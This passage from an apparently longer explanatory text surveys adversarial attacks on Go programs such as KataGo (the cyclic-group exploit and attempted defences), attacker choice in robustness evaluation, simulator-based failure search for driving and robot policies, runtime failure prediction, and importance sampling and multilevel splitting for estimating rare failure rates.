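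A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, it lost the territory because those stones were still there. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

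The researchers repeated the training against this corrected KataGo, and the new adversary learned a different trick. When playing White, for example, it places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to build a closed ring of black stones around them, while it surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the white stones inside, which is easy because they have few empty points left. But it plays elsewhere until White fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

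Wang and colleagues call such a ring a cyclic group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested an explanation. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from neighbouring points. It may have learned to judge whether a group is alive by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, this information could come back round and lead the network to count the same empty points twice. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two boards that were identical except for one stone, which completed the ring on one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few places at layer 26. This suggests where the mistake arises but does not show that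 double counting causes it.

### From one program to others

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, so few users could defend themselves this way.

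Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that a stranger was running on a public Go server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

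The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This was partly because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently. Other people have since used the ring to beat both of these programs by hand, as well as FineArt and Sai. The adversary's low win rates therefore understate how widely these programs share the weakness.

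### Three defences

By December 2022, volunteers had started training KataGo to resist the attack. They began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was already forming. Similarly, the CoinRun agent had learned to look for the coin after training that included a few levels with a misplaced coin. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this network, the adversary won 47% of games with the network using 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

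Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The adversaries always had 600 visits per move.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (added positions) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
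| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (more added positions) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
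| Transformer network | Original cyclic adversary, no new training | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The added positions came from the original adversary's games and from online players who found other kinds of ring. In February 2024, KataGo's developer also added positions from Tseng and colleagues' first two new adversaries. By May, another adversary was winning with rings bigger and more elongated than the original ones.

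The "gift" adversary, which does not use a ring, sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that capture, so a group that KataGo had effectively captured survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under that rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing by giving away the stones.

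For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the victim until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. By the end, it usually beat every earlier adversary when it had at least 16 visits, but it still often lost to the final one. It had also become worse at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from when both had 4,096 visits.

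The defence did make some attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games when the victim had 512 visits but only 4% when it had 4,096. A tester who reported only one of these win rates could have called the program badly broken or nearly safe, depending on which one they reported.

The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which can directly combine information from any points on the board. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it, and won 78% after further training. That training took about 400 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Convolution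 therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness, though a deeper transformer might do better.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays its equal may never learn what happens to a ring when an opponent attacks it properly. Ju, Wu and colleagues provide some evidence in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that self-play isn't the whole explanation either. They trained their networks on a million games between strong human players, then started 720 games for each network from positions that contained a ring. The original cyclic adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of its games. Human games probably contain few rings under attack too, so both kinds of training may leave the same weakness just because they lack examples.

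A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24% of these games. This is a clear improvement, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against this network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had looked even safer until someone trained an adversary against it.

KataGo now uses transformers, and in September 2026 its training site reported that training was going well with the new models. These models may evaluate rings more accurately than the old ones, but a low loss rate against the 2022 adversary would not be enough to show that.

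### Do the failures form one region?

Nobody had described the ring as a weakness of Go programs before 2022, so the first attack did not confirm a prediction. Testers can now look for the pattern on a board without running the program. It is a closed ring of one colour around stones of a second colour, with more stones of that second colour surrounding the ring from outside. A tester who used this description to predict where the defended programs would fail would usually have been right, because all but one of Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries won by capturing rings.

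That count makes the failures look more concentrated than they are, because most of these adversaries began as copies of earlier ones that already used rings. The gift adversary and the separately trained one in the table are exceptions, since both began from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. The first found the gift, and the second found a kind of ring. Wang and colleagues' two searches, which began from random networks, found the passing trick and the ring. So two of the four searches that began without a ring strategy found one.

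The ring is still the most serious of the three weaknesses. The passing trick worked only against KataGo with little or no search, and the gift lost much of its effect as KataGo searched more. Some ring attacks also became less effective with more search, but others kept winning at 65,536 visits and beyond.

A set of failures that is easy to describe can still be hard to remove by training. In the nine-round experiment, the victim learned to handle the rings it had seen in training but kept losing to rings of a different size, in a different place, or with a different group inside. People find these differences trivial because capturing the stones inside works every time. The network had apparently learned something narrower than this rule. The description "rings" is good enough for testing, but developers who train a network on a sample of rings can't assume that it will handle the rest.

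In the nine-round experiment, training adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that generating many different attacks with less computation might eventually make a Go program robust.

### Would ordinary play have revealed the ring?

KataGo had been public for about three years when the attack appeared, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in that time. Self-play didn't remove the weakness. The public training run began in November 2020, and by July 2026 the KataGo site listed more than 95 million training games.

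Strong opponents have little reason to use the adversary's strategy, because it works very badly against anyone who answers it correctly. In self-play, both sides misjudge the ring in the same way, so the side that could capture it is unlikely to try. A ring could therefore survive to the end of the game without the network learning that it could be captured.

Even if rings occasionally decided ordinary games, people would have had trouble noticing. Suppose KataGo plays 100,000 games against an equally strong opponent, a ring comes under attack in one of them, and KataGo loses that game. It would lose about 50,000 games in total, so the ring would account for one loss in 50,000. Someone reviewing a random sample of those losses would almost certainly find other mistakes first. Nearly all of the adversary's wins, by contrast, involve a ring.

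The adversary shows that, in the formula for failure shares, f(A) can be close to 1 while P(A) in ordinary play is close to zero. The ring was a contrived situation until 2022. Publication then raised P(A), because people who read about the trick began to use it on public servers. The adversary is rewarded only for winning, so its wins don't show which failures might have come up without an attacker. To find those failures, a tester has to restrict the search to plausible situations.

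We also learn little from the adversary about how KataGo handles rings that form in other ways. The adversary steers towards rings that KataGo misjudges, so its win rate overstates how often KataGo would fail with a typical ring. Starting games from given positions, as Ju and colleagues did, could provide a fairer estimate if the positions came from ordinary games, but they took theirs from the adversary's games.

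### Which attackers to try

A policy's score under attack always depends on the attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) measured how much in a September 2026 experiment with simulated robots that learn to run or hop. The attacker makes small changes to the robot's sensor readings, within a fixed limit, rather than playing against it, and learns which changes do the most harm.

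How well an attacker learns depends on settings such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations of settings for one attack method, counting each combination as one attacker. They ran all 432 against six policies with different defences and picked the strongest 5% for each policy, or about 22 attackers. The six lists had little in common. A tester who finds the best settings against one policy and reuses them on a second may therefore overestimate the second policy's robustness.

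How much a policy's score falls also depends on the type of attacker. One defended walking robot scored about 5,780 points without interference. The strongest attacker of one type reduced its score to 4,701, a loss of less than a fifth. A second type reduced it to 3,737, and a third to 1,624, a loss of 72%. The full evaluation tested each policy against 2,328 attackers of the three types, whereas earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200.

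Averages over attackers can also be misleading. Suppose policy X scores 4,000 against 95 attackers and zero against the other five, while policy Y scores 3,500 against all 100. X has the higher mean (3,800 against 3,500) and the higher median (4,000 against 3,500), but anyone who finds one of the five attackers can reduce its score to zero. Andam and colleagues found a real case among five policies they tested against the 432 attackers, where both the mean and the median ranked a policy with catastrophic failures above one that had none.

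They recommend reporting the lowest score, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. This choice can also change the ranking. On the walking robot, their own method beat one rival method when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but lost to it when they included more.

The mean also depends on which attackers testers include, because a list of attackers, unlike a representative sample of ordinary situations, has no natural frequencies. Adding 50 weak attackers would raise the mean without making the policy any safer, and a real opponent who can choose won't pick a weak one. Weak attackers don't change the lowest score, but trying more attackers can still lower it. The lowest score is therefore an upper limit on how well the policy does against the worst possible attacker, and even after trying 2,328 attackers, testers can't tell how far below that limit the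 true figure lies.

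## Searching simulators for failures of driving and robot policies

Testers of a driving policy usually want to find crashes that could happen on a normal street, whereas a Go adversary can use any legal move, however unlikely. Testers can look for these crashes in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, and guide the search with a model of how likely each event is.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tester keeps the policy and the simulator fixed and varies only the disturbances. Disturbances are the things in a scene that the policy doesn't control, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how noisy a sensor is. The disturbances in one run form a sequence x = (x₁, …, x_T), with one entry per time step. A probability model p(x), built from recordings or expert judgement,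 gives the likelihood of each sequence. The tester also needs an exact definition of failure, such as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

Falsification is the search for any x that makes the policy fail. Adaptive stress testing is the search for the most probable x that does so:

maximise log p(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the policy failing,

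where sₜ is the state of the scene at step t. The logarithm doesn't change which sequence is most probable, but it turns a product of many small numbers into a sum. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an article that presents the method, gives the reason for caring about probability: in surroundings as unpredictable as traffic, nobody can eliminate failures completely, so developers need to know which ones are likely.

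### The search loop

With five possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ sequences, far too many to try. Drawing them at random takes too long if failures are rare. Both kinds of search therefore repeat four steps:

1. Propose some sequences of disturbances.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with each sequence.
3. Score each run.
4. Adjust the proposals towards the sequences that scored best.

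The score has to show how close a safe run came to failing, because otherwise the search has nothing to go on until it happens upon a crash. For collisions, testers often use the miss distance, the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian during the run. A falsification search tries to reduce this distance and can stop at the first crash. Adaptive stress testing has to continue, because a more probable crash may exist. Corso and colleagues describe a cost that handles both stages:

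cost = miss distance if the run is safe, or −p(x) if it fails.

Minimising this cost leads the search from safe runs to crashes, and then from improbable crashes to more probable ones.

Many methods can carry out step 4. The cross-entropy method, for example, might draw 1,000 sequences, keep the best 100 and fit the next round of proposals to those. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) also lists genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning, the approach it associates with adaptive stress testing. In adaptive stress testing, a second policy observes the scene and picks the next disturbance. It typically receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) as its reward at each step and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. This resembles training a Go adversary, except that less likely disturbances earn lower rewards.

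These searches don't look inside the policy, so they work on networks of any size, but they can't prove that a policy is safe. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both sampling methods like these and formal methods such as reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could reach. Formal methods can prove that no failure exists, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions of parameters generally too large for them.

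### A car and a pedestrian

In *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) tested a rule-based driving policy on a scene with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A much simpler version is enough to show how the two searches differ.

A car travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps into the road when the car is D metres away, but a parked van hides the pedestrian for another h seconds, during which the car covers 10h metres. The car brakes as soon as it can see the pedestrian, and stops with a margin of

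margin = D − 10h − 10 metres.

A margin of zero or less is a collision. Suppose D averages 30 metres with a standard deviation of 3, h averages 1 second with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Then

log p(D, h) = constant − ½ [((D − 30)/3)² + ((h − 1)/0.4)²].

| Case | D (metres) | h (seconds) | Margin (metres) | Probability density relative to the average case |
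|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average crossing | 30 | 1.0 | 10 | 1 |
| A crash that falsification might return | 19.5 | 1.2 | −2.5 | 1 in 518 |
| Worst crash within four standard deviations | 18 | 2.6 | −18 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| Most probable crash | 26.4 | 1.64 | 0 | 1 in 7.4 |

A falsification search that draws D and h evenly from a wide range could easily stop at D = 19.5. A search that keeps reducing the margin will end at the worst crash the tester allows. Adaptive stress testing returns the last row, where the pedestrian steps out slightly late and the van hides them for slightly longer than usual.

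These cases call for different responses. At D = 19.5, the car would have hit the pedestrian even if the van had hidden them for only the usual second, so a developer might attribute the crash to the pedestrian and leave the policy unchanged. The most probable crash involves nothing very unusual, and the car would have stopped with almost 7 metres to spare if it had slowed to 8 metres per second beside the van.

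The most probable crash depends on p, though. If h had a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, that crash would be at D = 23.1 and h = 1.31, and would look much more like a case of a pedestrian stepping out too late. A tester with a poor model of how long vans hide people will get a poor estimate of the most likely crash.

### Turning single failures into a region

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. A single failure doesn't show the full range of conditions that cause failures. In the example, the car crashes whenever D is at most 10 + 10h, but neither search returns this rule.

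A tester can find the rule by looking for the boundary between success and failure. With h set to 1 second, the car stops safely at D = 30 and crashes at D = 15, so the boundary is between them. The tester then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining range: 22.5 (safe), 18.75 (crash), 20.6 (safe) and 19.7 (crash). These four runs narrow the boundary to within a metre. Repeating the search with h at 0.5 and 1.5 seconds gives boundaries near 15 and 25 metres, and a line through the three points describes the whole region.

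Runs near the boundary are more informative than runs elsewhere because their outcomes are hard to predict. Once the tester knows that the car crashes at 15 metres, another crash at 12 adds little information. The finished description uses only the positions of the car, the van and the pedestrian, so a tester can also count how often such situations occur in street recordings. The tester can use that frequency to estimate P(A), the probability of meeting the region, which the search does not measure.

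Real tests have more dimensions and noisier outcomes. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) mapped the failures of a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. Kim varied eight features, including the object's weight, size and shape, the friction between object and gripper, and the number of obstacles. The arm succeeded in 33% of 10,000 runs spread evenly over the possible combinations. For each continuous feature, Kim then found the ranges in which the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time, and did another 10,000 runs with all of these features within those ranges.

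A statistical model fitted to the 20,000 runs gives the friction μ at which an object of mass m (in kilograms) has a 50% chance of success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The equation gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim's text puts the second value at 0.62. An engineer could check a new object against this curve before letting the arm touch it.

The description is useful but rough. Kim's full risk model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success 78% of the time, up from 75% before the extra runs. Only about 31% of the second batch counted as boundary coverage, though Kim had expected even sampling of the narrowed ranges to give about 40%. This is likely because the method analyzes one feature at a time. If the arm nearly always lifts light objects and nearly always drops heavy ones, its success rate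 at a given friction can be 50% even though few runs are near the boundary.

The mapped policy was also a hand-written controller. A learned policy might have a more irregular boundary that no such simple equation would describe. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) suggests the more general approach of estimating the whole distribution of failures. A tester can then use that estimate to find individual failures, the most likely failure and the overall failure probability.

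### Keeping the search varied and realistic

If a policy has several failure regions, a search that settles on the easiest one will miss the others. Corso and colleagues mention adding a term to the search's objective that rewards exploration. Another method is to choose randomly among harmful disturbances instead of always taking the worst.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the random method in a system called ADV-0. A traffic model trained on recordings proposes several paths for another car. ADV-0 estimates the total reward J that the driving policy would get with each path, then picks path k with probability

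exp(−Jₖ/τ) / Σ exp(−Jⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly ADV-0 favours the most harmful path. If three paths would leave the driver with rewards of 10, 11 and 20, ADV-0 picks them 73%, 27% and almost 0% of the time at τ = 1, and 44%, 40% and 16% of the time at τ = 10.

ADV-0 also updates the traffic model so that it generates harmful paths more often. The model is trained only on pairs of paths that are far enough apart and differ enough in how much harm they do. A penalty keeps the model close to the original, so the other cars still drive roughly like real ones. Because J includes progress and comfort as well as safety, the search can also find failures without a crash, such as a car that stalls at a junction.

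The paths ADV-0 generated for the other car were less probable under the traffic model than ordinary ones, but scored about as well on a measure of realism. A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning collided in 41% of scenes when the other car followed these paths, compared with 17% when that car followed its recorded path. A cruder, rule-based attack caused collisions in 70% of scenes, but training against it helped less. Averaged over five kinds of test, policies trained against ADV-0 crashed in 24% of scenes, those trained against the rule-based attack in 29%, and those trained on recorded traffic alone in 32%.

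The paper also tested the policies on dangerous scenes from real recordings. When the surrounding cars could react, policies trained against ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic. The generated failures must have had something in common with dangerous situations on real roads, though these tests took place in a simulator.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to realism with its system, E². The system's traffic model starts from random noise and removes it in stages until realistic paths remain. At each stage, E² pushes a few cars towards a collision with the car under test, with a penalty that grows with the square of the push. To choose the cars, it looks for groups that are already close to colliding with one another and excludes those that couldn't plausibly get in the way.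 When Guo and colleagues chose the same number of cars at random, the collision rate was 29% instead of 54%.

On scenes from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, E² caused a collision in 60% of runs. The next best method reached 51%, but its traffic was less realistic, and vehicles left the road in 3.3% of its runs, against 0.14% for E². The most realistic method caused collisions in only 1.2% of runs. These figures measure how well each search method causes crashes, so they are not crash rates for ordinary driving.

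Guo and colleagues then compared three driving policies under equally strong attacks: a lane follower with hand-written rules, the Intelligent Driver Model, and BITS, which is partly learned.

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Front impacts | Side impacts | Rear impacts | Relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-following rules | 51% | 11% | 43% | 29% | 2.1 m/s |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 51% | 26% | 25% | 26% | 2.2 m/s |
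| BITS | 26% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 19.7 m/s |

The impact columns add up to more than the collision rate, so some runs must count under more than one kind of impact. Guo and colleagues think the lane-following policy is vulnerable to cars that cut in because it sticks rigidly to its lane. BITS crashed half as often as the other two, but its crashes were much more violent, so weighting each failure by its severity could make BITS look like the worst of the three.

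This is weak evidence about learned policies in general. The comparison includes only one partly learned policy, and nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/35, which suggests about 35 runs per policy. If so, BITS had nine runs with a collision. Still, the table shows that two policies with the same overall collision rate can fail in different ways, so a list of dangerous scenes found with one policy may be a poor test of another.

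It is also unclear how many of these crashes a good human driver could have avoided. A search that controls the other cars can drive one into the side of the tested car and count the crash as a failure. Corso and colleagues cite work that reduces this problem by penalising other cars for breaking traffic laws. A tester could also count only the collisions that the policy caused.

### When the simulator is wrong

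Every result so far depends on the simulator, which can show a crash that would not happen on a road or a safe run where a real car would crash. Rear-end collisions caused by replayed cars, as in Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, are a simple example of the first error.

Searching for failures makes false crashes more of a problem. Suppose a policy would really fail in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the simulator wrongly shows a crash in 1% of the others. Then about 100 of the 110 simulated crashes are false. If the simulator's errors occur in particular situations, such as when two objects touch at an odd angle, the search will also return to those situations, because it rewards crashes whether or not they are real.

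Kim gives an extreme example of how much the simulator can matter. GR00T N1.6, an NVIDIA robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions, was trained further on tasks like those in LIBERO, a set of tasks in the simulator MuJoCo. It then succeeded in 97.65% of attempts on LIBERO. The same trained network failed every time in Kim's 68 industrial scenarios, which run in the simulator Isaac Sim. Six other entries that work from images and instructions also scored zero, while the hand-written controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios.

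Kim attributes the gap to differences between the two simulators, but the objects, table layouts and cameras differed too. The hand-written controller's success proves that the tasks are possible, but not that Kim connected the learned policies correctly, because the controller may not need the camera images or the conversion of the network's output into arm movements. Kim, whose company makes the test, reports no trials on a physical robot, so we can't tell which simulator was closer to reality.

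*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same policies fail in the same way in world models and in conventional simulators. A world model is a network that learns to predict what a robot's camera will show after each movement. A policy can act inside it as it would in a conventional simulator, without anyone having to build the scene by hand.

One of their tests concerns the boundary between success and failure. In RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, they found 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. They remeasured the success rates with fresh runs, so that pairs selected by luck would not distort the result, and then tested seven world models on each pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model showed a smaller change than the simulator.

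In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models showed the success rate rising, one showed no change, and the other two showed a drop of only 20 points. A boundary search inside these models would probably have missed the failure. Chance variation can't explain such errors, because when the researchers repeated the conventional simulations, the change went in the same direction at least 95% of the time.

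World models can also exaggerate failures. In one LIBERO task, a robot has to put a tin of soup and a tin of tomato sauce in a basket. Three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18%, 36% and 26% of runs in the conventional simulator, but in 100%, 100% and 98% of runs in the world model DreamDojo. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on the right step but thought the policies could almost never do it.

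Zhang and colleagues also compared six of the world models with a physical G1 humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The robot made 50 attempts with each of four policies per task. The models' estimates of how often the policies made planning mistakes and handling mistakes were off by between 9 and 24 percentage points on average. A2World was the most accurate on sweeping, where its estimates also gave some indication of which policies made more of each kind of mistake. Its estimates for clothes gave no such indication. Four policies per task are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

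The boundary test used the conventional simulator as ground truth and did not include the physical robot. It therefore shows that world models and conventional simulators give different boundaries, but not how well conventional simulators match the real world.

Testers can check for false crashes by repeating the most important crashes in a second simulator or on a closed track. They need only a few trials, because the search has already picked the cases. Failures that the simulator misses are harder to catch, because the search returns no cases to repeat. Testers can find them only by running the policy outside the simulator in situations where the simulator shows no problem.

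### Predicting failure during a run

A robot can also check for signs of failure while it runs, which may catch failures that searches missed. An obvious sign is an observation unlike those in earlier successful runs.

Random network distillation measures this unfamiliarity with two small networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. Training teaches the second to reproduce those outputs on observations from successful runs. On similar observations, the two networks continue to agree. On very different ones, the second has had no chance to learn what the first will output, so they tend to disagree. If g is the fixed network and f the trained one, the unfamiliarity of an observation o is

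s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖,

the distance between their outputs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, apply this to robots that learned by imitation. Their two networks receive the policy's own internal summary of the camera image, which makes the score more sensitive to differences that matter to the policy than to differences in individual pixels. They need no examples of failure, only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

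A policy can succeed on unfamiliar observations if what it has learned carries over. For example, a robot that has only stacked small blocks may manage slightly larger ones. Robots also fail in familiar scenes, such as when a block slips. Römer and colleagues saw both outcomes in their tests, where they created unfamiliar scenes by changing the sizes and positions of objects.

Römer and colleagues therefore added a second warning sign, the policy's uncertainty about what to do. Their policies can propose many different movements for the same observation, and they measure the entropy of these proposals, which is low when the proposals form a few tight groups and high when they are scattered. Measuring how far apart the proposals are would be misleading, because a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side will propose two different paths without being unsure of either. Their system,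 FIPER, raises an alarm only if unfamiliarity and entropy both stay high over a short period.

Römer and colleagues report the average of two rates, the share of failures that triggered an alarm and the share of successes that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. Averaged over three simulated tasks and two on real robots, unfamiliarity alone scored 67%, entropy alone 74%, and FIPER, which combines them, 78%. On the real robots, FIPER scored 85% for folding a rope into a pretzel and 96% for pushing a chair. The researchers chose some of each method's settings based on results from these same tasks, so performance on a new task may be lower.

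Testers can define a region as "unfamiliar to the policy" before seeing any failure, but many runs in that region succeed. With the settings that gave 78%, FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. When either warning sign alone could trigger the alarm, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

How useful such an alarm is depends on how often the robot fails. If it fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, FIPER would catch about nine of the failures and raise about 350 false alarms, so about one alarm in 39 would be correct. That may be acceptable if the robot responds by slowing down briefly, but not if it has to stop and wait for a person.

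## Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A search that finds a crash doesn't show how often the crash would happen in use, because the search picked the disturbances that led to it. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two search methods, one of them adaptive stress testing, find failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain simulation finds none. The truck's operator would still want to know how often to expect such a failure.

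The operator needs the average failure rate,

p = Σ P(x) f(x),

where P and f have the same meaning as before, but for single situations x instead of regions. A search can stop at one situation with a high f(x), but an estimate of p has to account for every situation that adds noticeably to the sum.

### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw situations as often as they occur in use, which is Brunswik's representative sampling, and count the failures. Suppose n independent runs produce none. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ and falls to 5% when np is about 3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that

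p ≤ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the policy could still fail once in a thousand runs.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that judges the harm of one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million miles without one. By the 3/n rule, its cars would have to drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident before the company could be 95% confident that they are worth deploying. Strictly, the company would have to repeat the test after every software change.

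Measuring a failure rate takes even more runs than putting a limit on it. If a policy fails with probability p on each run, a tester will see np failures on average in n runs, and this count typically varies by about √(np). The relative standard error is therefore 1/√(np), so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Seeing that many one-in-a-million failures takes about 100 million runs. If each run takes a second, a single computer will need more than three years.

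### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for this. The tester draws situations from an altered distribution Q instead of P. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by Q(x) doesn't change the total:

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from Q in which each failure counts as w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. If the test makes a situation a thousand times as common as it is in use, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. With cᵢ = 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n runs is

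(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ.

Suppose a policy always fails in a region that it reaches once in a million runs, and never fails elsewhere. The altered sampling reaches this region in 10% of runs, so each failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. About 10% of the runs fail, so the estimate is about 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. The estimate varies only with the share of runs that reach the region, so its relative standard error is √(0.9/(0.1n)) = 3/√n, which is 10% when n = 900. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

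The best possible Q for this policy would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in use. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Building this Q requires already knowing p, so testers have to approximate it.

A poor approximation can give a badly wrong answer with no warning. Suppose the policy also always fails in a second region, which it reaches in one in a million ordinary runs, but the altered sampling reaches it only once in ten million. The true failure rate is now two in a million. A test of 900 runs has about one chance in 11,000 of reaching the second region, so the tester will almost always estimate a rate near one in a million, with an apparent standard error of 10%.

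If a run reaches the second region, its failure has a weight of 10 and adds 10/900, which makes the estimate more than 5,000 times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the estimates, averaged over a huge number of repeated tests, would equal the true rate. Hardly any single test here would come close to that rate, though, and if Q can never reach the second region, the average is wrong too.

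Drawing half of the runs from P keeps every weight at or below 2, which limits the overestimates. But a test of 1,800 such runs would still miss the second region 99.9% of the time. Importance sampling is efficient only if the tester, or a search, has already identified the regions where most of the failures occur.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose a tester scores each run of a driving policy by the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. Let F₁ be the runs with a gap below some threshold, F₂ the runs below a smaller threshold, and so on down to Fₘ, the collisions. Each set lies inside the one before, so

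P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

Six factors of 10% make one in a million. A common version, subset simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw N runs from P and set the first threshold so that a tenth of them fall below it.
2. Starting from that tenth, make small random changes to the disturbances until there are N runs below the threshold. A rule for accepting changes keeps likely disturbances more common than unlikely ones, as they are under P, and rejects any change that takes a run back above the threshold.
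3. Set the next threshold at the closest tenth of the new runs, and repeat until at least a tenth of the runs are collisions.
4. Multiply the proportions.

If all the runs were independent, each stage of N runs would add about 9/N to the squared relative error. Six stages would add 54/N, so a relative standard error of 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all. In practice, each new run resembles the one it started from, so the tester needs more runs.

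*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views on methods for testing driving systems, describes a version that learns its scenarios from real traffic. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques and that their main difficulty was the number of features that can vary in a scene.

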